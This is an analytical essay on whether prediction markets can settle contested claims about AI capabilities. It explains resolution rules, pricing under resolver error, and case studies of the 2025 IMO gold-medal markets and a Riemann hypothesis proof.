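# Can prediction markets settle contested claims about what AI can do?

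## How prediction markets work and who decides the outcome

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a designated decision-maker rules that a stated event has happened. Traders bet on elections, sport and the weather, and lately on science and artificial intelligence. The price of a contract shows roughly how likely the traders think the event is, and it changes as news comes in.

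Each prediction market contract ends with a person or group declaring the answer. When the contract is about a contested claim, they have to settle the same dispute the traders were betting on. Claims about what AI systems can do are an appealing subject for these markets because companies announce results that critics doubt and outsiders often cannot check. A price looks like a neutral summary of the argument.

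### The contract and its price

The simplest contract has Yes shares, which pay $1 if the answer is Yes and nothing otherwise, and No shares, which do the reverse. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of market designs, contrast this with a bookmaker's bet, where the customer pays a fixed stake and the odds determine the payout. In a prediction market, a winning share always pays $1 and the price reflects the odds. Because all Yes shares are identical, an owner can sell one to anybody before the event.

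Traders in a prediction market don't have to trust each other to pay. The economist Robin Hanson explained why in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), using a bet on rain. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One is worth $10 if it rains on Monday, and the other is worth $10 if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank already holds all the money it will owe. The buyer keeps one coupon and sells the other. If the rain coupon then sells for $3.20, the traders are in effect estimating a 32% chance of rain.

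If a Yes share costs p dollars and pays $1 if the outcome is Yes, a trader who puts the probability of Yes at q expects to make q − p per share. Manifold, a play-money site, gives the example of a share that costs 50 cents when the true chance is 60%, which earns 10 cents on average. A trader who thinks the price is too high can buy No at 1 − p and expects to make p − q. Purchases use up the cheapest offers first, which pushes the price toward the buyer's estimate, and the expected profit falls to zero when p reaches q. Fees and the cost of locking up money for months make traders stop a little short of that point.

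A trader with better information can profit from correcting the price without waiting for the outcome. Someone who buys a contract at 40 cents, publishes the evidence and sees the price rise to 70 cents can sell immediately for a 30-cent profit.

Market prices can be close to expert estimates. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) compared estimates of the chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record. Traders on Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, put it at 34%, traders on the US exchange Kalshi put it at 32%, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projections put it at 28%. In the same article, Richard Borghesi, a finance researcher at the University of South Florida, warned that a price may reflect only short-term sentiment or the way a contract is written.

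### One contract from listing to payout

In October 2024 HBO was about to air a documentary on Bitcoin, whose inventor used the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto and never came forward. The director had promised an unexpected answer about who the inventor was. A day after the trailer came out, Polymarket opened a market on whom the film would name, with fifteen candidates and an "other/multiple" option. Trading volume reached $44 million in five days.

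False leaks circulated, including fake end credits and a fake email from an HBO executive, but Rahman and colleagues report that prices hardly moved. Prices did move when CNN reported that the director had confronted a suspect face to face, which ruled out three candidates who had died. On the day of the broadcast, a review in Fortune revealed the name as Peter Todd, who was not on the original list of fifteen.

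Several other parts of the market turn an event like this into a payout. The *resolution criteria* are the written rules that fix what counts as Yes, what counts as No and by when. The *resolution source* is the evidence named in the criteria, which for this market would naturally be the film. The *resolver* is whoever makes the official decision, called the *resolution*. The *oracle* is the whole procedure that brings the answer into the market, including any challenges and appeals. Somebody has to report what was in the documentary because the market's software cannot check this itself. Under Polymarket's current rules, anyone may propose an answer by putting down a deposit, typically $750, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it within two hours. After two challenges, the question goes to a vote. Winning shares then pay $1 each, and losing shares become worthless.

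Traders in this market didn't need a view on who invented Bitcoin. Shares in Todd were a bet that the film would name him, and they were worth the same whether or not the film was right.

### Who decides on four venues

Holders of a token from UMA, a separate blockchain project, vote on disputed Polymarket outcomes. Polymarket keeps some influence because it may publish clarifications after trading has begun. Voters should take the clarifications into account, but the clarifications may not change the basic intent of the question. Only Polymarket's short-term markets on asset prices are resolved without proposals and votes. In those markets, a fixed rule determines the result from the opening and closing prices supplied by a data feed.

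Kalshi decides the outcomes of its own markets. According to *Market Outcomes*, a Kalshi help page, every contract names its rules and its source of information, and the company uses these to determine the result after the contract expires. This takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the source's data arrive. Kalshi's contract terms also let the company open a review before it pays, at its sole discretion, and its *Rulebook* (2024), filed with the US derivatives regulator, provides for an Outcome Review Committee. According to *Mantic Monday*, a forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a staff member with good judgment decides whether events fit the criteria.

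Who decides the outcome can change who gets paid. During Bad Bunny's halftime show at the 2026 Super Bowl, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone and did not audibly sing. Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on who would perform. According to *It's Not on the House*, a note on ambiguous contracts by the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket's contract resolved to Yes because a live, in-person appearance qualified as a performance, while Kalshi read its own terms more conservatively. Trading volume exceeded $47.3 million on Kalshi's market and $10 million on Polymarket's.

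On Manifold, the rule is "Whoever created the market gets to resolve it!" Traders use a play currency called mana, which they cannot turn into cash. Creators can use their judgment and settle on a percentage between Yes and No, so people can ask questions that no official source will ever answer, such as whether the creator will enjoy the metaverse. Moderators overturn a decision only in exceptional cases. Under Manifold's guidance on when to step in, they weigh the creator's autonomy against the need to resolve markets quickly and clear up confusing ones.

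Metaculus is a forecasting site that describes itself as similar to a prediction market but not one, and nobody trades on it. Forecasters enter probabilities, the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and each forecaster receives a score once the question is resolved. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question. They can also decline to answer it, by marking it "Ambiguous" when it is unclear what happened in the world or "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. For the most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group who decides. Its competition rules otherwise leave the final resolution to its sole discretion. Under Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines*, moderators reject any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve,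 unless it is important enough to justify the work. A disputed claim about an AI system can easily take longer than that.

### The parts of a capability claim

A capability claim says that an AI system can do a certain task at a certain level under certain conditions. It is contested when informed people disagree about whether it is true or what evidence would show it. One contested claim is that an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematics leaves less room for opinion than most fields, so any kind of dispute that can arise over this claim can also arise in other fields.

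In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the community around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, had verified it. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a small play-money market, offers four answers: pure human effort, an AI model, human-AI collaboration, or no proof.

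The *task* is to prove the hypothesis, and mathematicians agree on its exact statement. They can still disagree about what success would show. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, took the proof as a sign that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. A sceptic can accept the proof but reject that broader claim.

The *conditions* concern how much help the system had. The Manifold market reserves its "pure human" answer for a proof without significant AI assistance, so someone has to decide what counts as significant. Mowshowitz's headline puts Claude first, and the post has a section on how much Alpöge mattered. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), a news report, credits the proof to Alpöge and describes the work as AI-assisted. A trader holding "AI model" and a trader holding "human-AI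 collaboration" could each argue that the same event supports their answer.

The *evidence* could be the computer check, the verdict of a journal's referees or the opinion of experts. The Manifold criteria require peer review, a prestigious journal and recognition by leading experts, so a computer-checked proof does not count until a journal has published it. The background text to another Manifold question, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, contains the phrase "formally accepted proof", which could mean a proof that a formal checker has verified or one that an institution has formally approved.

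The *threshold* is how much of the evidence is enough, and by when. People can argue over which journals are prestigious and how many experts must agree. "By 2028" can mean before that year begins or before it ends. For a more ordinary AI claim, the threshold would be a test score or a success rate, and people would argue over where to set it. Manifold's small market has stood at 86% for "no proof". Someone who bought that answer expecting the problem to stay unsolved was wrong about the mathematics, but may still win the bet if no journal publishes a proof in time.

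Metaculus recommends asking whether a clairvoyant could say definitely if the event in a question had happened, a test it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. One of its examples of a question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", since it is unclear how to tell one type of AI goal from another. Metaculus advises replacing such a question with several narrower ones that can be checked.

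### Hanson's proposal

The best-known argument for betting on such disputes is Hanson's 1990 paper, which *Social Epistemology* published as *Could gambling save science?* (1995). Hanson argued that academic institutions reward people for being popular more than for being right, and that peer reviewers risk nothing personally when they judge a paper. He proposed "idea futures", which would let scientists bet on how a controversy will eventually be settled. Journalists would report the odds as the current consensus, and funders would subsidise markets on the questions they wanted answered. The paper later helped inspire markets on whether psychology findings would replicate, according to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015).

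One of Hanson's scenarios shows how trading could pay for research. A laboratory spends about $300,000 to find out whether the neutrino's mass exceeds a certain value. The market price implies a 4% chance that it does, while the lab's experiment implies at most 0.1%. The lab quietly bets against the high value, publishes its result and spends a few months persuading other physicists. When the price has fallen to 0.7%, the lab starts to sell, and its trades bring in $400,000, about $100,000 more than the research cost. The lab makes this money by convincing other traders, before any judge has ruled on the question.

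Hanson wanted judges mainly as a fallback. In his design, each question has an author, who words the possible answers, and a judging organisation, which agrees to choose among them if necessary. The judges can split their verdict, so an answer they find 98% valid pays 98% of its face value. Their fee comes out of the traders' holdings, which gives traders a reason to sell before the judging date. Hanson imagined a market on continental drift, opened in 1915, that a body of geologists might judge a century later, when few people would still have money in it.

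He argued that people could trust the judges because traders choose them. Several organisations could offer to judge the same claim, and a lasting gap between the market prices under different judges would suggest that one of them was biased. Judges might also have to bet that a later and better-funded panel would uphold their verdict.

Today's venues have kept the betting and dropped much of this. A trader on Polymarket or Kalshi accepts the venue's oracle along with the question. The Super Bowl markets came close to Hanson's comparison between judges, but the two contracts had different terms as well as different deciders. Resolution is also much faster. Polymarket expects an undisputed resolution about two hours after the proposal and a disputed one in four to six days. That is enough time to confirm a football score, but experts may still be arguing about an AI claim by then, and Hanson's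 judges were safest when the right verdict had become obvious.

Some critics think science is unsuited to betting. One commenter on the forum post *Prediction Markets for Science* argued that sports have explicit rules, quick feedback and unambiguous results, while science is the complete opposite. Hanson had already argued that any system of rewards, including peer review, must pick some arbiter of quality, so a question that is hard to bet on is hard for the alternatives too. This is a good defence of markets against journals, but a much weaker reason to believe a particular ruling on a particular date.

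### Forecasting a decision

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Each contract in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* has its own deadline and pays Yes only if the institute officially announces an award by then. AIAIAI.FYI reported that in December 2026 the institute called the new proof of the hypothesis historic but withheld the money. Under its rules, a computer check is not enough, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and it must gain broad acceptance.

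A trader could be certain that the hypothesis is true and still lose money on "Before 2027", which Solflare has listed at 3%. Even after a proof, that contract pays only if the institute announces an award and the resolver rules that the announcement meets the criteria. Traders forecast those two decisions, and the resolver's ruling determines who gets paid.

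## What a price means when the decision may be wrong

If resolvers never made mistakes and somebody always tested a claim before the deadline, a price of 80 cents would mean that traders thought the claim 80% likely to be true. But resolvers do make mistakes, and a wrong answer "changes which outstanding positions receive the market's collateral", in the words of *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on settling prediction markets securely. Traders who expect errors will therefore pay more or less for a contract, and four probabilities are enough to calculate the difference.

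### The price formula

For a contract on the claim that an AI system can do some task, q now stands for the chance that the claim itself is true, s for the chance that the resolver decides Yes if it is true, and f for the chance that the resolver decides Yes if it is false. The chance of a void, which pays 50 cents on both sides, is v. Polymarket contracts can end this way. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) lists "unknown/50–50" beside Yes and No among the ordinary final values.

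A Yes decision can come about in two ways. The claim can be true and the resolver accept it, which has probability q·s, or the claim can be false and the resolver accept it anyway, which has probability (1 − q)·f. The sum is the chance of a Yes when there is no void. If traders pay what a contract is worth on average, its price is

p = (1 − v)[q·s + (1 − q)·f] + 0.5·v

Suppose traders think a claim is 80% likely to be true. They expect the resolver to accept a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, and they see a 5% chance that the market is voided and pays 50 cents. If the market isn't voided, the chance of a Yes is 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.741, and the possible void adds 0.025, so the price is about 77 cents. That is only three points below the probability traders give the claim. But even this fairly good resolver limits the price's range. If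 every trader were certain the claim was true, the contract would sell for only 93 cents, and if they were all certain it was false, it would still sell for 12.

A void can pay something other than 50 cents. After the dispute over Cardi B's halftime appearance, according to Steptoe, Kalshi returned $14.80 on $20 of No contracts, whatever their buyers had paid. That is 74 cents a share, which presumably left 26 cents for Yes, so 0.26 would replace 0.5 in the formula. Manifold refunds everyone's play money when a market ends as "N/A". A refunded buyer neither gains nor loses, so the void drops out of the price and p = q·s + (1 − q)·f. But invalidating a question reduces the incentive to take part, according to Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting*.

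A less accurate resolver distorts prices much more. Suppose there are no voids, but the resolver accepts a true claim 70% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. Traders who think the claim 80% likely will pay 64 cents, and traders who think it 50% likely will pay 55 cents. Their beliefs differ by 30 points but their prices by only 9 cents, because the formula multiplies any difference in belief by s − f, here 0.3. An outsider would conclude from the prices that the two groups roughly agreed.

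| s | f | Price if q = 0.8 | Price if q = 0.5 | Change in q implied by a 1-cent change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 point |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.525 | 1.2 points |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 3.3 points |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no answer |

The table assumes no voids.

### Working back to the claim

A reader who knows s, f and v can rearrange the formula to recover what traders think of the claim:

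q = [(p − 0.5·v) / (1 − v) − f] / (s − f)

With the numbers from the first example, this formula turns a price of 76.6 cents back into 80%. Because it divides by s − f, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in q when s and f are close. For the 64-cent price from the bad resolver, someone who estimates s at 0.65 instead of 0.70 will conclude that traders are 96% sure of the claim, while someone who estimates it at 0.80 will get 60%. When s equals f, the resolver is as likely to accept a false claim as a true one, so the price is the same whatever traders believe, and the formula divides by zero.

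Nobody publishes s and f. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that in markets where token holders vote on disputes, the price combines the probability of the event with expectations about the ruling, and casual readers cannot tell the two apart. A long record of past rulings would at least let readers estimate s and f for football scores, but a contested AI claim often raises a question that the resolver has never ruled on. Traders may also disagree about the resolver, so someone who believes the claim but expects a strict ruling and a sceptic who expects a lenient one can accept the same price.

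### True, shown in time, and ruled Yes

The number s combines d, the chance that somebody produces the evidence by the deadline, and r, the chance that the resolver reads the rules in a way that makes the evidence count. If the resolver never says Yes without evidence, s = d·r and f is zero. Suppose traders are 90% sure that a claim is true, think there is a 50% chance of a proper test in time, and expect the resolver to accept a good result 90% of the time. The price is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 40 cents. Traders who think the claim is only 45% likely to be true, but are sure that a test will happen, would pay the same.

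*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) measures how much Polymarket prices reveal about timing. Polymarket often lists one question with several deadlines, which the paper calls a deadline ladder. On February 21, 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, a contract for a strike by February 28 traded at 20 cents, by March 31 at 63 cents and by December 31 at 75 cents. A strike by February 28 would also count as a strike by December 31, so the December price reflects how likely traders thought a strike was at any point before the end of the year. Dividing 0.20 by 0.75 gives about a 27% chance that a strike, if it came by December 31, would come within the week.

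They then graded each day's prices with a logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecast gave a higher probability to what later happened. The probability of the right date is the chance of the event multiplied by the chance of that date given the event, so its logarithm is the sum of one part for whether the event happens and another for when. If the week to February 28 counts as a single interval, the Iran prices score log₂ 0.20, or about −2.3. Of this, −0.4 comes from doubt about whether there would be a strike and −1.9 from doubt about when.

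Across 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts, prices contained 0.25 bits of information a day about whether an event would happen, compared with a forecast from base rates. They contained 0.04 bits about when, compared with a forecast that gave every day the same probability. Timing therefore made up about one eighth of the information, though the estimate is uncertain and the true share could be zero. One day before the first public report, the most heavily traded contract was priced at 50 cents or more for 56% of unscheduled events and for all 51 central-bank decisions used for comparison. The contract for a US strike on Iran by February 28 traded near 60 cents in late January but had fallen to 7 cents the day before the strike.

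A low price on "an AI will do this by June" can also come from traders who expect it in September. Listing several deadlines would help separate them from traders who doubt it will happen at all, but prices would still depend on how the resolver reads the rules. That reading hardly affected Fan and colleagues' results. They kept only events that a single report could settle, and outcomes worked out from the first reports matched Polymarket's rulings in 98% of the markets on those events. The resolver's reading could matter more for contested capability claims, which a single report does not settle.

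A true claim can lose even when the resolver applies the rules faithfully. According to a commenter on LessWrong, a Kalshi market on whether the US government would forgive student debt defined what would count as broad relief, but also required a law or an executive order. The government announced relief by another route, so holders of Yes lost. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz Championship that allowed only one winning outcome. Officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, so at least one true claim had to lose.

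### How much ambiguity is tolerable

The LessWrong post *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (aphyer, 2024) discusses a Polymarket contract on Venezuela's presidential election. The criteria named official Venezuelan information as the primary source but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting. Nicolás Maduro's government announced that he had won, and the opposition published more believable figures showing that he had lost. Maduro's price was 75% on August 2 and 57% on August 5. The next day, with $6.15 million bet, the market resolved to his opponent, Edmundo González. Traders had spent the week betting on which of the two sources in the rules would decide the outcome.

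An earlier post, *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, argues that when people who know the facts still can't tell how a market should resolve, its price is informative about the resolution process. For example, a hedge fund trading a vague question about Russian chemical weapons would do best to research the political sympathies of whoever wrote the question.

One reader replied that most markets resolve neatly, that it seemed fine for about 5% to end in dispute, and that traders could allow for the risk. aphyer answered that nobody would want to own a security with a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on the head of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Another commenter added that if the security's price fell, nobody could tell whether Google had bad news or Pichai was going bald.

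Defenders reasonably replied that someone holding positions in 10,000 markets might see 500 of them resolve strangely, but would win about as many of those as they lost, so the errors would mostly cancel. They added that real share prices also move for reasons that have little to do with the company, and that investors can usually find out why. Critics objected that financial markets could not work if each completed trade had a 5% chance of settling wrongly, and that bank balances and supermarket packaging, among other things, fail far less often.

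Suppose a share a of rulings are coin tosses and the rest are correct. The price is then p = (1 − a)q + a/2, where q is the probability that traders give the claim. If a is 5%, a claim that traders think 80% likely sells for 78.5 cents, and the coin tosses never shift a price by more than 2.5 cents. If these rulings are spread evenly over all markets, that error is tolerable for somebody who wants a rough probability.

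Aphyer's strongest argument is that markets resolve cleanly on events where other institutions would have reached an agreed answer anyway, and run into trouble on the controversial ones where a trusted answer would be most useful. One commenter put the rate of ambiguity across Polymarket at 0.3% to 1%. Another guessed that significant ambiguity affected a third of the AI questions on Metaculus and two thirds of those on Manifold, partly because benchmark questions rarely say whether a system may search the web or take a majority vote over many attempts. These were guesses, and the second commenter called ambiguity significant if it shifted their own estimate by more than ten points, which is a smaller effect than turning the ruling into a coin toss. If two thirds of rulings were coin tosses, a claim that traders thought 80% likely would sell for 60 cents.

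Averaging over 10,000 markets also doesn't help a reader who cares about one claim. It is little help to arbitrageurs, traders who try to bring prices into line across sites. If Yes costs 70 cents on one site and No costs 20 cents on another, buying both for 90 cents should guarantee a dollar. But if the sites rule differently, the pair may pay two dollars or nothing.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared matching markets across venues and found that prices typically stayed 2–4% apart even where trading was heavy. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices for Donald Trump differed by about 3 cents on average. Polymarket's contract depended on news networks calling the race, and Kalshi's on the inauguration. An arbitrageur also had to leave money in both positions until the markets resolved,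 so ambiguity was not the only cause.

### Thin trading and locked-up money

A price can be wrong even with a perfect resolver. When few people trade, a modest order can move the price by several cents. According to Nechepurenko, the effect of an order of a given size in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market fell by more than a factor of ten as the election approached. The market influenced commentators most during the summer, while trading was still thin. If s − f is 0.3, a random move of 3 cents looks like a ten-point change in how likely traders think the claim is.

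Waiting for a payout costs money too. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, points out that an expected profit of 10 cents on a 50-cent share is the same whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years a bond would earn more with less risk. Traders with better uses for their money stay away, so the price goes uncorrected.

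Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, write a contract's price as its expected payoff multiplied by a discount for the wait. Their example is Polymarket's market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. No traded at around 96 cents for months, which gave buyers about 4% for locking up their money for most of a year. A Yes and a No share are together worth a dollar, so Yes cost about 4 cents, which a naive reader would have taken for a 4% chance. They estimated from nearly certain contracts that traders wanted a return of roughly 3% to 7% a year. At 5%, a contract certain to pay a dollar in two years would sell for 91 cents.

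The cheaper side of a bet ties up less money, so a long wait for settlement pulls prices toward 50 cents. Maresca cites an estimate of 4.7 to 10.9 points for this bias from the old betting site Intrade, and a theoretical figure of about 6 points. His own experiment used language models as traders and found only 0.72 points when he lengthened the wait from four days to two years. He gave the models the same information at both horizons. Real traders know less about distant events, so the Intrade estimate may partly reflect that ignorance. The simulated traders may also be more rational than people. In the simulation, paying interest on open positions removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Kalshi pays such interest, and Polymarket does for selected markets. For an AI question due in several years, it is sensible to adjust the price by a few points before working back to q.

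### When the resolver looks at the price

The price depends on the resolver's decision, but it may also influence that decision. Nechepurenko distinguishes markets where only outside causes determine the outcome from markets where the price is one of the causes. His examples are elections and interest rates, but the same distinction applies to rulings. Someone voting on a disputed AI claim who finds the evidence confusing may take the market price of 85 cents as the answer.

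Suppose the evidence alone would give a 50% chance of Yes, and the resolver lets the price account for 80% of the decision. If someone pushes the price up to 60 cents, the chance of a Yes ruling rises to 58%. A trader who sells at 60 cents to correct the mistake can then expect to make 2 cents instead of 10, which is hardly worth the risk. In a more extreme case, the resolver finds the evidence unclear 40% of the time and then picks the market favourite. If the clear cases split evenly, a price of 70 cents is correct, because the chance of Yes is 30% + 40%, but a price of 30 cents is also correct, because the chance of Yes falls to 30% when No is the favourite. Whichever price traders settle on first will therefore look like a good forecast.

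Another loop arises when traders can influence how a market resolves. *Augur* (2015), the design paper for an early blockchain prediction market, considers a market on whether any of Augur's own reporters will miss a reporting deadline. A reporter who can buy enough Yes shares cheaply can miss the deadline on purpose and earn more than the bond costs. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes markets that resolve on evidence submitted by traders. A trader's forecast of the ruling then depends partly on what that trader chooses to submit, and can differ from the trader's view of the event. Some other designs settle on the market's own prices instead of an outside answer.

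Software can form such a loop without anyone intending it. Rahman and colleagues warn of feedback if AI systems write the news, trade on it and then settle markets from it. An article that reports a market's 85% price as evidence that an AI claim is true could then help settle that market.

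## How the wording of a question decides the answer

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an AI system had reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Traders on several sites had been betting for years on whether an AI would do this. After the announcements one market resolved to Yes, another resolved to No, and Yes shares in a third fell to a tenth of a cent. People argued a little about what the two systems had done, but the outcomes differed mostly because the markets had different resolution criteria.

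### What the two companies reported

IMO contestants attempt three problems on each of two days. They get four and a half hours a day and only pen and paper, and each problem is worth seven points. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points, and 67 of the 630 contestants earned one. Both AI systems scored exactly 35, solving the same five problems and failing the sixth.

The two results were checked differently. According to the blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Google DeepMind had arranged for IMO officials to grade its system, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its proofs, finalized each score only when all three agreed, and published the proofs. It said the model had kept to the contestants' time limits and had no tools or internet access, but outsiders could not check this. Neither system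 was available to the public. Google planned to give a version to trusted testers first, and OpenAI did not expect to release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

The result surprised most traders. One recalled that the odds of an AI gold fell from about 50% a week before OpenAI's announcement to about 26% by the time it came, because nobody had heard of a lab attempting it. The drop reflected a lower d in the price formula, the chance that somebody produces the evidence in time, and had little to do with how good AI was at mathematics.

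### Four markets on one exam

Polymarket's contract, "AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?", drew about $1 million in trades. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* specified detailed exam conditions, and its *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) covered only models that outsiders could use. In the table, the three Manifold markets appear as the bet market, the exam-rules market and the public-model market.

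| | Polymarket | Bet market | Exam-rules market | Public-model market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Yes required | A gold medal, shown by one of two named sources | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | A gold-level score, in reliable publications | Outsiders can produce gold-level solutions with the model |
| Which AI | Any, but both sources want open systems | Built before the contest, on Christiano's reading | Any that had not seen the problems | Known to the public and run by people outside the lab |
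| Time limit | None stated | 4.5 hours a day | 4.5 hours a day | None stated |
| Deadline | December 31, 2025 | End of 2025 | August 20, 2025 | None stated |
| Outcome | Last Yes trades at 0.1 cents | Yes | July scores fit Yes | No, on July 29 |

### Polymarket's two sources

Under Polymarket's criteria, the market resolves to Yes "if any AI gets a gold medal" at the IMO by the end of the year. The criteria then name two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad (AIMO) prize, and allow a Yes if either one demonstrates that an AI has won "the challenge/prize".

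The two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO prize, set rules for winning rather than record how AI systems do at the IMO. The Grand Challenge, which is for machine attempts at gold, requires developers to publish their system before the first day of the contest, so that outsiders can be sure it had not seen the problems. The AIMO prize rewards openly shared models. OpenAI and Google kept their systems private, so they could pass the gold threshold without winning either. The last buyers of Yes paid 0.1 cents and the last buyers of No paid 99.9 cents, which makes sense only if everyone still trading expected a No.

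Some people anticipated this problem. When a trader on Manifold noticed that real-money markets gave an AI about a 30% chance of winning gold while Manifold gave it 70%, another guessed that the real-money markets were asking about an open-source AI. In 2021, Yudkowsky had already called the Grand Challenge's open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people judging the claim true even when the capability existed.

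A question can reasonably be restricted to open-source AI. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) still had an estimate of August 2026 a few weeks after the two companies' announcements, which made sense because the restriction was in the title. Polymarket put the restriction two links away, so anyone who saw only its title and price would have concluded that AI had almost no chance of doing something it had already done.

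The same words without those sources led to the opposite ruling. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required only that an AI "must win Gold" in a given contest before the end of 2025, and its mathematics answer resolved to Yes. The loose wording caused trouble in the market's other subjects, which were physics, chemistry and biology. The market's creator promised to resolve those as pen-and-paper contests. A trader pointed out that the physics olympiad gives 20 of its 50 points for experiments, so a system that scored nothing on them could hardly win gold.

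Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* opened in November 2025, four months after the announcements, with the same two sources. In June 2026 a Yes share cost 82 cents. In July, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42, and official IMO graders checked their work. In analysts' own tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others also scored 42. By August a Yes share cost 15 to 22 cents.

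So the price fell by at least 60 cents while AI went from a bare gold to a perfect score. The formula from the previous section explains the fall. Once nobody doubts the claim, q is 1, and without a void the price is s, the chance that the resolver accepts a true claim. Background text on the contract's page lists reasons the resolver might not accept it. The IMO admits only human school students under 20, no AI was formally registered for the 2026 contest, and graders marked the AI systems' work separately. If "gets a gold medal" means receiving one as a contestant, the contract was unwinnable from the day it opened, but if it means reaching the gold-medal score, the event happened in July.

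The contract runs until December 31, 2026. Trading totaled only about $10,000 by August, and in June a single account took the No side of nearly all the latest trades, mostly for a few dollars each, so neither the 82-cent price nor the 15-cent price is good evidence of what a crowd believed.

### A bet that two people would judge

Christiano and Yudkowsky exchanged predictions in November 2021, during a longer argument about how AI would progress. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the 2022 to 2025 olympiads would win gold there. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano proposed scoring the predictions in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. Taking Yudkowsky's forecast as 16%, he would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit if an AI won gold. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth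 of a bit.

Christiano and Yudkowsky never quite agreed on the event they were forecasting. Christiano meant an AI that existed before the contest. Yudkowsky disliked the open-source rule, so he restated his forecast as being about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. A model finished in October 2025 that solved the July problems would satisfy Yudkowsky's version and fail Christiano's. This difference could decide a bet, although Christiano thought the looser version would have moved his own forecast only from 8% to about 10%.

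The market's creator avoided this problem by resolving to Yes if either man acknowledged success. If they disagreed, the creator would wait for them to confer and then still resolve to Yes. One trader on Manifold complained that this biased the market toward Yes, and gave the example of a company announcing in December 2025 that its new model had somehow never seen the July problems, which would by then be all over the internet. Another trader asked what would happen if everyone agreed that an AI had won gold, but nobody knew how long it had run or how many attempts it had made, and neither man said anything. The creator would be very surprised by that and had no rule for it. Others argued over whether a new model's score on the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano said on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

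Manifold decided that the criteria were too loose for its sweepstakes version of the market, in which traders could redeem winnings for cash. It called them "not really good enough" and closed that version as N/A on December 9, 2024, seven months before the contest. The play-money market stayed open. It stood at 45% in mid-2025, jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and resolved to Yes once Christiano confirmed that an AI had done it.

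It helped that the person confirming the result was the one who lost, and that Christiano had posted a long comment before the contest on how he would judge hard cases, such as partial credit and missing running times. He doubted that several of these problems would come up, and he was mostly right, because OpenAI and Google both kept to the time limit and said so. If a company had announced a gold without giving its running time, Christiano would have had to decide the market on his own assumptions.

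### Exam rules written in advance

The exam-rules market did not depend on any particular person's agreement. For a Yes, an AI had to earn a gold-level score on the 2025 problems within the contestants' time limits, without using the internet or having seen the problems beforehand. It could use any amount of computing power and write its proofs in ordinary language or in code that a computer checks. Reliable publications had to report the result by the end of August 20, local time at the contest site. The market's author allowed a month because that gave companies time to publish while leaving little chance that the solutions would enter a model's training data. A trader on the bet market called this version much closer to the spirit of "can AI do IMO".

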